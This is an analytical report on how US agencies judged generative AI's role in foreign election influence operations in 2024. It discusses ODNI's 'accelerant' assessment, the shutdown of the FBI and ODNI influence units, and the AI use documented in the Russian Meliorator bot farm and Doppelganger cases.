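# US Intelligence and Law Enforcement Views on AI in Foreign Influence Operations

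## Foreign malign influence and the US agencies that report on it

In September 2024, about six weeks before the US presidential election, American intelligence officials judged that generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video on request) was improving and speeding up foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 bodies of the US intelligence community (IC), published this judgement in its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024). An ODNI official told reporters that AI was "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool", according to Lyngaas's report for CNN.

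Officials published little of the basis for that view. To interpret it properly, readers need to know what officials count as influence, who was speaking, and how much each kind of official document can prove.

### Influence and interference

All governments try to influence other countries, through diplomacy, trade deals, cultural events and economic pressure. US officials distinguish malign influence from the rest mainly by its methods. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, the ODNI unit that led on the subject in 2024, published its definition that year in *An Introduction to Foreign Malign Influence* (2024). An activity qualifies if it is subversive, undeclared, coercive or criminal, and if it also aims to divide Americans, weaken their confidence in democratic institutions or shift US policy towards a foreign actor's interests. For example, an ambassador who signs a newspaper column arguing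 for lower tariffs is practising diplomacy, but the same column becomes malign influence if the embassy conceals its role by publishing it under the name of an invented American.

The Foreign Malign Influence Center wrote that it "does not evaluate the truth of foreign malign actors' messaging", so an accurate story that a foreign service plants in secret still counts as malign influence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community's Foreign Malign Influence Center* (2024) explains that Congress defined the term in statute as a "hostile effort" by, for or with the substantial support of the governments of Russia, Iran, North Korea or China, or of any other country that the center's director adds. The center's own definition also includes non-state actors. The operations that worried officials in 2024 were covert work for foreign governments and fit both definitions.

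Election interference, as distinct from influence, covers efforts to "degrade or disrupt the United States' ability to hold an election", according to the Foreign Malign Influence Center's *Foreign Malign Influence (FMI) and Elections* (2024). A website that imitates an American newspaper and runs invented stories about a candidate is influence because it tries to change what voters think, whereas breaking into a tabulation system to alter the vote count is interference because it changes the result regardless of what voters think. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) also counts bomb threats to polling places and ransomware that locks up voting data as interference.

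Some foreign influence activity can look like election interference. A foreign service that hacks a campaign may only want to leak embarrassing emails or gather information that helps it tailor its messages. ODNI warned in its *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024) that such espionage does not by itself show an intent to affect the conduct of the vote. Foreign actors may also falsely claim to have tampered with an election. Officials call this "perception hacking" and treat it as influence because the damage is to public confidence. The government does not always use the two terms consistently. The 2018 executive order that requires ODNI to report on both influence and interference after each federal election mentions only "Foreign Interference" in its title.

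The distinction matters because the AI judgement concerns only influence. In early September ODNI said it had not seen any foreign actor trying to interfere in the conduct of the 2024 elections. It thought that manipulation large enough to change a federal result would be very hard to hide from intelligence collection, post-election audits and the monitoring of a voting system spread across thousands of local offices. In a memo declassified on 16 October 2024 by Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, ODNI (2024) assessed that China, Iran and Russia, or actors affiliated with Russia, had the technical ability to get into some election-related networks. It judged that they would probably refrain from altering vote counts, because they could not expect to change the outcome undetected and would risk retaliation.

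### Who speaks, and on what evidence

ODNI speaks for the intelligence agencies jointly. It handled foreign malign influence through the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Congress created in December 2019 and ODNI activated in September 2022. By statute, the center was the government's primary organisation for analysing and integrating intelligence on the subject, with analysts from across the intelligence community and access to everything they needed. It also ran the procedure for warning the public about particular operations. A panel from the intelligence agencies first judged whether the information was credible. Senior officials from several departments then considered whether to recommend publication, and a group of cabinet secretaries and agency heads, or their designees, made the final decision.

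The FBI investigates foreign malign influence. Its Foreign Influence Task Force, which dates to 2017 according to VOA (2025), looked into efforts by states such as Russia and China to sway American opinion, particularly around elections. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, brings charges, seeks warrants and enforces the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. The Act requires people working in the United States for foreign principals to register and to label the material they distribute. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps the public and election officials understand the risks.

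These bodies publish different kinds of document, and a claim about AI weighs more in some than in others.

Unclassified intelligence updates deliberately give conclusions without sources. The law on ODNI's post-election assessments similarly requires the agency to publish as much as it can while protecting sources and methods. In its *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024), ODNI attributed to Russian actors a fabricated allegation against the Democratic vice-presidential candidate. It cited "newly available intelligence" and "several indicators of manipulation" in the electronic media it had reviewed, but described neither. Outsiders can weigh the wording, since "probably" and "almost certainly" signal different degrees of confidence, but they cannot check the evidence. The memo declassified in October includes details that are normally withheld, though officials removed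 some of the surrounding text. It describes a unit of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, trying in January 2024 to recruit a probably unwitting American to organise protests, and Iran's intelligence ministry offering another American travel money to attend one.

An affidavit is a sworn statement, in these cases by an FBI agent, that gives a court the grounds for a warrant. It can be very detailed, giving dates, payments, account names and internal messages, and lying in it is a crime. But it only has to establish probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that someone has committed a crime or that a search will turn up evidence of one. That is well short of the proof a jury needs to convict, and the judge normally hears only from the government. The agent also doesn't have to measure anything the warrant doesn't depend on, which may well include how much of an operation's output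 came from AI. Affidavits are still the fullest official record of the two Russian operations that the Justice Department disrupted in 2024, the Meliorator bot farm and the Doppelganger network of imitation news sites.

A press statement lacks the formal standing of an agreed intelligence assessment and is not made under oath. On 18 September 2024, ODNI (2024), the FBI and CISA jointly announced that Iranian hackers had sent unsolicited emails to people then associated with President Biden's campaign. The three agencies' joint backing gives the claim some weight, but the statement includes only what they chose to announce. A press release about a court case is best read alongside the filing it summarises.

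All three kinds of official document describe what foreign actors did, but seldom whether it worked. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that too many things influence voters for anyone to isolate the effect of one operation, and that US government investigations have focused on how common these operations are and what methods they use. ODNI's statement that AI had not revolutionised influence operations was not a measurement of how many votes they changed.

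### The 2024 election updates

The AI judgement came in the fourth of six public updates that ODNI issued before the election. Haines launched the series on 9 July. That day, Haines (2024) warned in *Statement from Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines on Recent Iranian Influence* that people tied to Iran's government had posed as activists online, encouraged protests over the war in Gaza and given protesters money. She added that Americans who took part did so in good faith and might not know whom they were dealing with.

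ODNI published the second update, *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024* (2024), at the end of the month, 100 days before the vote and just after Biden had left the race. It focused on how foreign governments hid their role in influence operations. Moscow was using influence-for-hire firms, and Chinese government entities had worked with a technology company to produce covert content more efficiently. Both arrangements made it harder to trace an operation to its sponsor. The early September update contained the finding of no interference, and the update of 23 September dealt mainly with AI. The two October updates covered congressional races and then the weeks between election day and the inauguration, when ODNI expected foreign actors to attack the legitimacy of the result.

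ODNI's updates became more explicit about the candidates over time. In July, ODNI wrote only that Russian actors were "seeking to back a presidential candidate", although an official quoted by CBS News had already said that Russia's preferences had not changed from past elections. By early September, ODNI had written that Moscow was trying to help former President Donald Trump and hurt Vice President Kamala Harris. *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024) gives ODNI's plainest account, and this table draws mostly on it.

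| Country | Presidential race | Congressional races |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Preferred Trump | Sought to help candidates it expected to oppose aid to Ukraine |
| Iran | Preferred Harris; sought to avoid an outcome it thought would raise tensions with Washington | ODNI had observed no effort |
| China | Not seeking to influence the result | Targeted candidates of either party whom it saw as a threat to its core interests, especially over Taiwan |

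ODNI judged that all three governments were also trying to some degree to deepen divisions in American society, an aim that did not depend on who won. Their reason was most likely that a divided country looks weak and has less attention to spare for what they do elsewhere.

### The closure of the two bodies

Within ten months of the election, the Trump administration had dismantled both the FBI task force and the ODNI center. Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered the task force disbanded first, on 5 February 2025, her first day in office. The order is one sentence on the fourth page of the Department of Justice's *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025), which NBC Connecticut (2025) counted among 14 memos issued that day. Bondi also restricted criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, and under a related statute on agents of foreign governments,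 to conduct resembling traditional espionage. She directed the department's foreign-agent specialists to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance.

Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced on 20 August 2025 that she would shrink the Foreign Malign Influence Center as part of a reorganisation called ODNI 2.0. The center's core functions were to move into the National Intelligence Council, which writes the IC's longer-range assessments, and ODNI's Mission Integration directorate. Gabbard did not formally abolish the center. Under the statute, the director may terminate it on 31 December 2028, after notifying Congress that other parts of the IC can take over its work. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told reporters that Gabbard was ending the center "in all but name", according to Arab News' *Trump slashing intelligence office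 workforce and cutting budget by over $700 million*.

Gabbard gave the administration's best-known reason, that this work curtailed free speech. Bondi's memo gave two others, freeing resources for more pressing priorities and ending "risks of further weaponization" of prosecutors' powers. In ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation, Gabbard's office called the center redundant because other units already monitored foreign influence, and put the savings at $7 million or more a year. It also accused the previous administration of using the center and its predecessors "to justify the suppression of free speech and to censor political opposition". It cited the *New York Post*'s October 2020 story about Hunter Biden's laptop, alleging that ODNI's election-threats office had coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on how to respond before Twitter removed the story.

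That example is weak support for closing the center, because the episode involved a predecessor office during Trump's first term, almost two years before the center opened. The fact sheet says only that the center's later dealings with social media companies "may have been used" against Americans. Just Security's *What Just Happened?*, a critical reply to the announcement, says that the center never recommended censoring a source or told citizens what to believe, and notes that it publicised Iranian efforts against Trump as well as Russian efforts on his behalf.

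The underlying concern is stronger than the example. Foreign operators spread their messages through real Americans, some of them unwitting, so an office that tracks those messages will also encounter a lot of lawful domestic speech. The Congressional Research Service had raised this concern in November 2024, when it listed the protection of Americans' civil liberties among the questions Congress might ask the center. As one safeguard, the center refused to judge whether messages were true. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that was enough in practice, because the disputed contacts were mostly private.

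Critics objected that the government was lowering its defences while foreign capabilities grew. After the February order, Issue One, a political reform group, said Americans were now more vulnerable to online attacks from foreign adversaries. By then the Department of Homeland Security had also put CISA's election security staff on leave. In September 2025 two Democrats on the House China committee, Raja Krishnamoorthi and André Carson, wrote to Gabbard about GoLaxy, a Chinese company that was reportedly using AI to make influence operations far more effective. They wrote that the cuts were "stripping away the guardrails that protect our nation from foreign influence", according to The Spokesman-Review.

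The cuts to staff and offices are well documented. CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* reported that thousands of federal workers were cut from election security tasks. Some functions moved elsewhere, and in September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cyber and intelligence agencies to prioritize defending the midterm elections (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense*). Just Security therefore overstated the change when it wrote that the United States had "effectively ended any meaningful government role" against foreign interference. Still, *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) found in mid-October, three weeks before the vote, that state officials and companies were getting less federal help than before.

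## What officials meant by an accelerant that is not yet revolutionary

US officials described AI as an aid to foreign influence months before they settled on the word "accelerant". On 29 February 2024, FBI Director Christopher Wray told a national security conference that generative AI was "lowering the barrier to entry" for foreign adversaries and making their efforts "more realistic and more difficult to detect", as Matishak reported in *US facing unprecedented election threats 'enabled by new technology,' FBI director says*. In April, a government guide for election officials listed voice cloning alongside older tricks, such as copies of real websites at addresses with hard-to-spot typos, according to Nextgov's *Foreign adversaries using AI to push disinformation, crumble election process, US warns* (2024).

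Haines (2024) gave the fullest early account, telling the Senate intelligence committee on 15 May that AI was making relatively sophisticated influence operations cheaper and harder to trace. Operators could produce more authentic-looking messages, more efficiently, and adapt them to different languages and cultures. Her example was a fake recording of a candidate and a journalist discussing rigging the vote, released two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023. Experts soon found signs of AI manipulation, but Slovak law restricts campaigning and media commentary in the 48 hours before polls open, so news organisations and the government struggled to expose the fake. The candidate narrowly lost. Haines did not say who had made the recording or claim that it had decided the result.

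In *Statement of Larissa L. Knapp* (2024), delivered at the same hearing, Knapp, an FBI executive assistant director, said that AI had made it easier to create fake accounts and media. She said it let less sophisticated adversaries do things they couldn't do before, and let sophisticated ones work more efficiently and on a larger scale.

### From July to September

At ODNI's first election briefing, on 9 July, an official told reporters that "AI is a malign influence accelerant" because foreign actors were using it to tailor synthetic content "more quickly and convincingly", according to The Washington Times (2024). The official gave examples from abroad. Before Taiwan's election that January, China had probably been behind dozens of videos in which AI-generated newscasters read from a book of supposed scandals about the island's president. In India, millions of people had clicked on AI-generated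 advertisements showing Prime Minister Narendra Modi and other politicians, though the newspaper's account mentions no foreign sponsor for them. Officials also named Russia and China as the leading adversaries in the use of AI. They added that China was using it more to explore American political themes that might be useful later, as Defense One reported in *Russian influence ops are the 'preeminent threat' to November's elections* (2024).

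On 23 September an ODNI official added the second half of the phrase, "not yet a revolutionary influence tool", explaining that "information operations are the threat, and AI is an enabler". The official also said that the AI use the agencies had seen in foreign elections "is now happening here", according to Michigan Public's *U.S. officials say Russia is embracing AI for its election influence efforts* (2024).

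A government that wants to mislead American voters has to choose its themes, produce the material, publish it and get people to look at it. AI can help with several of these steps, but the operation would exist without it.

It is less clear how much had changed since July. The Hill's *US adversaries using AI to enhance disinformation effort ahead of election* (2024) described the September warning as a shift, because officials had previously seen adversaries push AI content abroad but not in the United States. But VOA's *Russian election meddlers hurting Biden, helping Trump, US intelligence warns* (2024) noted that on the day of the July briefing, the Justice Department announced action against the Meliorator bot farm, which used AI to create fake American social media accounts. The two reports are hard to reconcile unless officials meant only content about the election itself.

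### What each country did with AI

Russia had produced more AI content about the election than Iran or China, in text, images, audio and video. ODNI wrote in its September update that some of this material portrayed prominent Americans and some dwelt on divisive subjects such as immigration. The material fitted Moscow's wider effort to help Trump and damage Harris. But ODNI added that Russia had released and spread it to varying degrees. The ranking therefore measures production and is weak evidence of how many Americans saw the content.

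Chinese and Iranian operatives prepared AI fakes for the closing weeks of the 2020 campaign but never released them, according to *US intel says AI is boosting, but not revolutionizing, foreign efforts* (Lyngaas, 2024). Some US officials who saw that intelligence thought it showed that neither country could deploy deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations of real people, well enough to seriously affect the race.

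Iranian actors used AI to help write social media posts and articles for websites that posed as news outlets. They published in English and Spanish, targeting voters across the political spectrum on subjects including the war in Gaza and the candidates. An ODNI official said one benefit of generative AI was overcoming language barriers, and that Iran had focused on immigration because it considered the issue divisive. A month later, FBI and CISA's *Just So You Know* (2024) was more cautious, stating only that Iran was "probably" using generative AI. The two agencies did not explain the difference.

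China used AI to improve its image around the world and to aggravate American arguments over drug use, immigration and abortion. Pro-China actors made artificial news anchors and gave fake accounts AI-generated profile pictures. ODNI had not seen China use AI in any specific operation to sway the outcome of a US election.

Some of the most prominent fakes of the campaign needed little or no AI. In one video, a woman claimed that Harris had hit her with a car in 2011 and driven off. There is no evidence that this happened. ODNI attributed the video to Russian influence actors and listed it among media made by "less sophisticated means". CyberScoop's *Adversaries' generative AI use isn't fooling the masses* and Michigan Public reported that an official confirmed the actors had staged it without AI, and that Microsoft had already found they used paid performers and a website posing as a San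 Francisco television station. Lyngaas reported that another Russian-made video, supposedly showing Harris supporters attacking someone at a Trump rally, drew at least 1.5 million views on X. Officials gave no comparable figure for anything made with AI.

It was also hard to tell AI manipulation from ordinary editing. Russian actors had altered videos of Harris's speeches, and the ODNI official said they might have used conventional editing tools or AI. Clint Watts of Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center told a conference that month that subtle changes to real video fooled viewers better than wholly AI-generated footage, and that Russian operators had gone back to making such changes. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Watts also thought crowds were very good at spotting deepfakes, while people viewing them alone were more easily fooled. If that is right, a fake sent by private message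 could be more dangerous than one posted publicly, even if far fewer people see it.

### The three conditions

ODNI did not present the limits of AI as permanent. It wrote that the risk to US elections depended on whether foreign actors could do three things:

- get past the restrictions that companies build into many AI tools, and remain undetected while doing so;
- develop sophisticated models of their own;
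- target and distribute AI-generated content strategically.

"Foreign actors are behind in each of these three areas", an official said at the September briefing.

The first two are largely alternative ways to obtain good material. A Russian operator who wants a fake recording of a senator can try to trick a commercial service into making it, but the company may notice and close the account. If the operator's agency had a capable model of its own, no outside company could refuse the request or keep a record of it. Either way, the operator still has to get the recording in front of voters. The written update joins the three items with "and", while CyberScoop and The Washington Times both quote the official using "or". Read strictly, "and" means that an adversary would have to succeed at all three before the risk became serious. The practical reading is that it needs one of the first two plus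 the third.

Foreign governments also relied on people most for distribution. In its late-July update, ODNI wrote that these governments continued to use Americans, witting and unwitting, to introduce their narratives, promote them and make them credible. In September, it was watching for attempts to pass AI content through prominent figures, publish it through fake accounts or news sites, or present it as a sensational leak. The Justice Department accused RT, the Russian state broadcaster, of channelling nearly $10 million to American influencers, who already had audiences that a text generator cannot supply. The influencers said they did not know where the money came from.

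Officials offered little evidence that foreign actors lagged. The ODNI official told reporters that AI content was "not as believable as you might expect" and that various tools could often identify it. This is a reason to doubt AI's power in 2024, and it is hard to reconcile with Wray's February warning about fakes that were harder to detect. Fakes may have become more convincing while still falling short of what officials had feared.

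Detection is limited evidence, however. The agencies can count only the fakes they catch, so they can infer little about the ones they missed from a high success rate among known fakes. A forensic tool may also flag a recording that would fool most listeners. The claim about targeting needs some qualification too, because the same briefing included the remark that Russia had a better understanding than other actors of "how US elections work and where to target". Knowing which states matter is different from getting a message to the voters there, but ODNI did not say which part of targeting Russia did badly.

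### Four meanings of "accelerant"

The word covers at least four different claims, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Meaning | What would show it | What officials said in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Less money or labour for each article, image or account | Haines said AI reduced the cost of relatively sophisticated operations |
| Greater volume | More items or accounts from the same organisation | Knapp said AI could increase the scale of operations |
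| Better tailoring | Content that suits the language and concerns of a particular audience | ODNI officials said AI helped actors tailor content faster and more convincingly |
| Greater effect on audiences | More people reached, persuaded or moved to act | Officials published no estimate |

Officials were fairly consistent about the first three meanings. The FBI and CISA similarly wrote in October that generative AI was "exacerbating pre-existing tactics" and that foreign actors were using it to produce and distribute more compelling material faster and at greater scale. None of this establishes the fourth meaning. Cheaper, more plentiful and better-written propaganda might persuade more people, but only if they see it.

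Publishing more posts does not necessarily reach more people, as an invented example shows. Suppose a propaganda office runs 50 fake accounts, each with 20 real followers and no followers in common, for a total audience of 1,000. Its staff write 100 posts a day, two for each account, and every follower sees both, which makes 2,000 views a day. The office then adopts a text generator and publishes 1,000 posts a day with the same staff. Output has risen tenfold and the labour cost of each post has fallen by 90 percent. But if the platform still shows followers only two of each account's 20 daily posts, the office still gets 2,000 views from the same 1,000 people, and the other 900 posts go unread.

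The office could escape this limit in several ways. Better writing might lead followers to share more posts with their friends. A celebrity with 500,000 followers might repeat a single claim, which would extend the office's reach more than all the extra output. Or AI might help the office run 500 convincing accounts instead of 50. If each new account also attracted 20 followers, the audience would grow to 10,000. AI would then be helping with distribution as well as production, and it would be harder to distinguish accelerating an operation from changing it. Officials had seen early signs of this. Adversaries were using AI to go "back and forth with people in the comments", according to Good Morning America's *Russia and Iran using AI to influence US election*, although the report has no details on how often they did this or how well it worked.

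### How far the judgement can be tested

ODNI never published a threshold for "revolutionary", so almost any growth in the use of AI could count as further acceleration. If a critic pointed to a thousand new fake accounts, or to flawless Spanish from an Iranian operator who does not know the language, an official could reply that these were old methods done faster. ODNI also worded its judgement narrowly, writing that AI was improving "aspects of" influence operations and that "thus far" the agencies had not seen it revolutionise them. Because this describes only what the agencies had observed by then, later developments cannot show that it was wrong when ODNI wrote it.

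The three conditions partly answer this objection. They are more informative than the word "revolutionary" alone because they identify developments that would have raised the risk. Proof that Russia had built a model comparable to the best commercial ones would have counted against the official view, as would an AI-made fake that spread widely among its intended voters before anyone exposed it.

These conditions are only partial indicators, though. ODNI attached no measurements to them, so outsiders cannot tell how far behind foreign actors were or how much they would need to improve. The first condition includes remaining undetected, and the agencies would have little to observe if an adversary managed that. The conditions also concern the risk to elections, which could rise sharply without a revolutionary change in methods. The Slovak recording, for example, was a single clip released at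 a well-chosen moment.

Official statements in the final weeks of the campaign did not revise the judgement. On 21 October, ODNI said it expected foreign influence efforts to intensify, especially through social media posts, some of them probably AI-generated or AI-enhanced. On 4 November, the day before the vote, ODNI, the FBI and CISA warned that Russian actors were making videos and fake articles to undermine confidence in the election. One video showed a false interview with someone who claimed to know of election fraud in Arizona. The joint statement does not mention AI, which is consistent with AI being a secondary tool. This is weak evidence, though, because the statement's word "manufactured" could describe a staged interview or a synthetic one.

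The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021) had explained that such judgements cover activity and not its effect on votes or opinions, because the intelligence community monitors the intentions, capabilities and actions of foreign actors and does not analyse American public opinion or political processes. CyberScoop reported that officials at the September 2024 briefing declined to discuss the scope or impact of the AI operations, partly because that would require monitoring social media activity protected by the First Amendment.

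That restraint has a sound basis in civil liberties, but it makes the claim about distribution the hardest of the three to check. Officials said foreign actors lagged in getting AI content to voters but gave no figures for how many voters it had reached.

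## What AI did in the Meliorator and Doppelganger operations

The Justice Department took court action against the Meliorator bot farm in July 2024 and the Doppelganger network in September. The documents from the two cases describe specific tasks, tools and people, so they show what AI contributed more clearly than ODNI's updates do. In both operations, AI helped make fake identities or content, while people chose the messages. Neither case produced good evidence of how many Americans paid attention.

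### Meliorator

A bot farm is software and infrastructure for creating and running many personas, or invented people, from one place. RT started work on one in early 2022 because its leaders wanted ways to distribute material beyond television. A deputy editor-in-chief led the development, according to the US Department of Justice press release that announced the case, *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (9 July 2024). Programmers who hid their names and their location in Russia began buying infrastructure in April 2022.

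In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organisation with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members included the deputy editor and other RT employees, and they had access to the bot farm.

The FBI explained the software in *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), which it wrote with the US military's Cyber National Mission Force and Canadian and Dutch agencies. Operators used a control panel with one tab for "souls", the false identities, and another for "thoughts", the actions those identities would carry out.

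To make a soul, an operator selected some characteristics or an archetype, which is a template for accounts with similar politics. An algorithm filled in the rest, including the persona's location, beliefs and life story. Meliorator then registered the persona on X. Under "thoughts", the operator could have one persona or a whole group like, repost or comment on other people's posts, adding a video or a link. The software could also choose a message's topic and framing to suit the archetype, so conservative and liberal personas might present the same claim about Ukraine differently.

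Meliorator produced three kinds of account:

- **Full profiles** had a photograph, a cover image, a name, a location and a short biography that indicated their politics. They did most of the work of spreading messages, and AI generated their profile photographs.
- **Near-empty profiles** had little more than a username. They mostly liked posts that others had already shared.
- **Profiles built from collected data** drew on information that a web crawler, a program that copies material from websites, had gathered. They were very active, attracted followers and repeated disinformation from other accounts.

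The agencies thought the profiles built from collected data looked the most legitimate, and wrote that these had "no AI-ties". AI therefore helped create the busiest accounts but not the most convincing ones. It is uncertain how much AI contributed even to the full profiles, because Meliorator took photographs, biographical information and other details from the open-source tool Faker. Programmers commonly use Faker to fill test databases with made-up names and addresses, which does not require generative AI.

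One invented persona, "Ricardo Abbott", claimed to live in Minneapolis. In late 2023 he posted a video in which Vladimir Putin described parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from the Russian forces that had freed them from Nazi control. The Justice Department published four examples of the bot farm's posts. All were videos with Russian government narratives, and three showed Putin. None was about the US election, although one was a reply to a candidate for federal office. The absence of election content may explain why officials announced this case in July but still described AI content about the election as a new development in September.

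The software could answer direct messages but generally avoided doing so, because a conversation would have required real-time replies. As of June 2024 it worked only on X, although references to Facebook and Instagram in the code indicated that the developers meant to expand.

FBI Director Wray called the action "a first in disrupting a Russian-sponsored Generative AI-enhanced social media bot farm". "First" describes the disruption, so Russia may have run such bot farms before. Wray also said that Russia had intended to spread AI-generated disinformation and was using AI to increase the scale of its work. The published examples support his claim about scale better than his claim about content, since AI contributed most clearly to the accounts rather than their posts.

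The main measure of scale is the 968 X accounts that the FBI obtained a warrant to search. The US Department of Justice did not report how many followers the accounts had or how many views their posts received. X had suspended a significant number of the bot accounts before the government acted, which must have limited their reach somewhat.

### Doppelganger: from the Kremlin to the reader

Doppelganger was a larger operation with a longer chain of command. The FBI obtained internal files from one of its contractors, the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public relations company. An FBI agent quoted these files at length in the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), which the department released on 4 September when it announced the seizure of 32 domains.

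The agent wrote that Sergei Kiriyenko, the first deputy chief of staff in Putin's executive office, directed the work. SDA's founder, Ilya Gambashidze, took notes on at least 20 meetings at the Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. At one, Kiriyenko gave his opinion of proposed propaganda themes, and Gambashidze recorded which ideas were "well received". A few months later the contractors were submitting articles to Kiriyenko's office, and in January 2023 Gambashidze wrote, "They are expecting fake news from us every day."

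SDA and a sister technology company, Structura, then copied the websites of real news organisations, using cybersquatted domains (web addresses registered to imitate someone else's). An article on the fake *Washington Post* site carried the newspaper's logo and layout and a real reporter's name and photograph, and the menu links led to the genuine site. Another Russian organisation, ANO Dialog, ran news brands it had invented, including Reliable Recent News (RRN), Election Watch and 50 States of Lie.

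Readers had to follow a direct link to reach a cloned article. Search engines generally did not list the articles, and the sites' home addresses showed a blank page or an error. The operators posted links in social media comments through fake profiles posing as Americans, and they also bought adverts.

One SDA document set a target of 60,000 comments a month for France and Germany combined, but warned that using them to share links to SDA's own sites was "ineffective" because platforms treated large numbers of links to little-known sites as spam. It recommended linking to influencers' posts and existing news articles instead, or posting memes. An AI tool could write the comments cheaply, but that would not stop platforms from treating the links as spam.

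### What AI added to Doppelganger

The agent connected AI to two kinds of work, advertising and writing.

The evidence on advertising came from records that Meta, the owner of Facebook, provided under a warrant. The operators had set up pages with names such as CNN California and California BBC. According to the agent, Meta's records showed the "apparent use" of AI tools to make images and videos for adverts attacking American politicians. Elsewhere in the affidavit, the agent wrote without that qualification that Doppelganger had "relied on artificial intelligence to generate the content". The opening summary mentions AI only in "some cases". Together, these passages support the claim that AI made some of the adverts, but not that it made all or most of them.

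The agent cited records from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Someone had used five email accounts linked to Doppelganger to register for OpenAI's services and had bought access "to generate and edit articles and comments" for RRN and other sites in the network. Browser cookies tied one of the five accounts to an RRN email account and another to 37 more email accounts, almost all named after ANO Dialog's invented news brands.

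OpenAI investigated accounts connected to the operation and described how they used its models. One group of users had the models translate articles from Russian into English and French, and many of the translations later appeared on RRN. The Russian texts seem to have been original compositions, so a Russian writer probably produced the argument for much of RRN's output and AI translated it. The same group used the models to generate short comments about the articles, which were then posted on social media. Another group used the models to generate, proofread and correct articles in French.

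SDA also paid translators, although other parts of the network used a chatbot for translation. The FBI found at least 27 translation invoices, worth the equivalent of thousands of dollars. One from 18 December 2023, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, listed six files whose names matched articles on the fake *Washington Post* and Fox News sites. The translators may have used AI themselves without it appearing on the invoices.

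The planning documents also describe a lot of human labour. SDA's proposal for a campaign aimed at Israelis and American Jews included separate groups to monitor the media, analyse public opinion, think up stories, produce content, distribute it and compile reports. It also included translators and special correspondents in Israel. Together they would publish four articles, 20 social media posts and 300 comments a day. According to a manual for a campaign in Ukraine, each article would be "professionally edited" and come with ten comments and three teasers for social media.

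People also made the strategic decisions. A plan for the 2024 US election, the Good Old U.S.A. Project, included messages for voters in six swing states. Another, the Guerrilla Media Campaign, advised staff to use "a minimum of fake news and a maximum of realistic information". SDA kept a list of more than 2,800 influencers in 81 countries, about a fifth of them American, so it could follow what they said.

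When the department announced the seizures, Wray said they exposed the Russian government's "reliance on cutting-edge AI to sow disinformation". Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco spoke of "AI-generated false narratives", according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation*. Both statements go further than the evidence. Wray was right that AI mattered, since the OpenAI accounts and the adverts show that parts of the network used it regularly. But the operators used commercial services open to ordinary customers, and the agent did not estimate how much they depended on them. Monaco's phrase is harder to defend because, although AI wrote or translated some of the text, Gambashidze's notes show officials and contractors choosing the narratives themselves.

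### What the documents show about reach

Most of the numbers in SDA's files are targets. One proposal described a network of 200 accounts on X, four for each American state, that would gain a million subscribers within a year. The proposed Ukrainian news portal was supposed to reach 100,000 readers a day. SDA was pitching work to the Kremlin, so it had a reason to promise a lot. The agent wrote that SDA tracked public opinion on internal dashboards to judge its effectiveness, but quoted no results from them.

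SDA also treated exposure by its opponents as a sign of success. In a file of press clippings, it claimed that Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". The clippings include a *Der Spiegel* report on an analysis for the German foreign ministry, in which experts found more than 50,000 fake accounts that had posted over a million German-language tweets in about a month. That is about 50 times as many accounts as the FBI searched in the Meliorator case, but these figures measure output, not readership.

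| | Meliorator | Doppelganger |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | RT employees and an FSB officer's organisation | SDA, Structura and ANO Dialog, under Kremlin direction |
| What AI did | Made profile photographs and possibly other persona details | Made images and videos for some adverts; wrote, edited and translated articles; wrote comments |
| What people did | Built the software, chose persona types and directed their actions | Chose themes, wrote Russian originals, planned campaigns and did at least some of the editing |
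| Known scale | 968 X accounts searched | 32 domains seized, plus many other sites and accounts |
| Evidence of reach | No audience figures | Targets, but no measured results |

The cases support three of the four senses of "accelerant": lower cost, greater volume and better tailoring. They include no measurements of these three, and they provide no real evidence of the fourth, a greater effect on audiences.

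### Why the government could seize the domains

The government relied mainly on sanctions and money laundering law for the two actions, and its legal argument would have been the same if the operations had not used AI.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreign people and organisations, and makes it a crime to violate those restrictions wilfully. The Treasury sanctioned Kiriyenko in 2021 and added SDA, Structura and the heads of both companies in March 2024. None of them had a licence to obtain domains from American companies. The government argued that when their associates leased domains from US providers, those providers unwittingly supplied a service to sanctioned people and companies.

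The money laundering charge followed from this. It is a crime to send money into the United States from abroad to promote certain offences, including sanctions violations. The operators' payments for domains could therefore count as money laundering even if the sums were tiny and the money came from a legal source. The government can seize property involved in such a transaction. In the Meliorator case, it similarly argued that the FSB's use of American domain names broke sanctions law and that paying for them was money laundering.

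Prosecutors had a second argument against the Doppelganger sites that copied *The Washington Post*, Fox News and the Jewish news outlet *Forward*. These sites displayed registered trademarks, so the government could treat them as tools for trafficking in counterfeit services. The argument did not apply to the brands ANO Dialog invented, because they infringed no American trademark.

None of these arguments depended on AI, which helps explain why the documents include little about the models despite their detail on payments and servers.

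### What the seizures achieved

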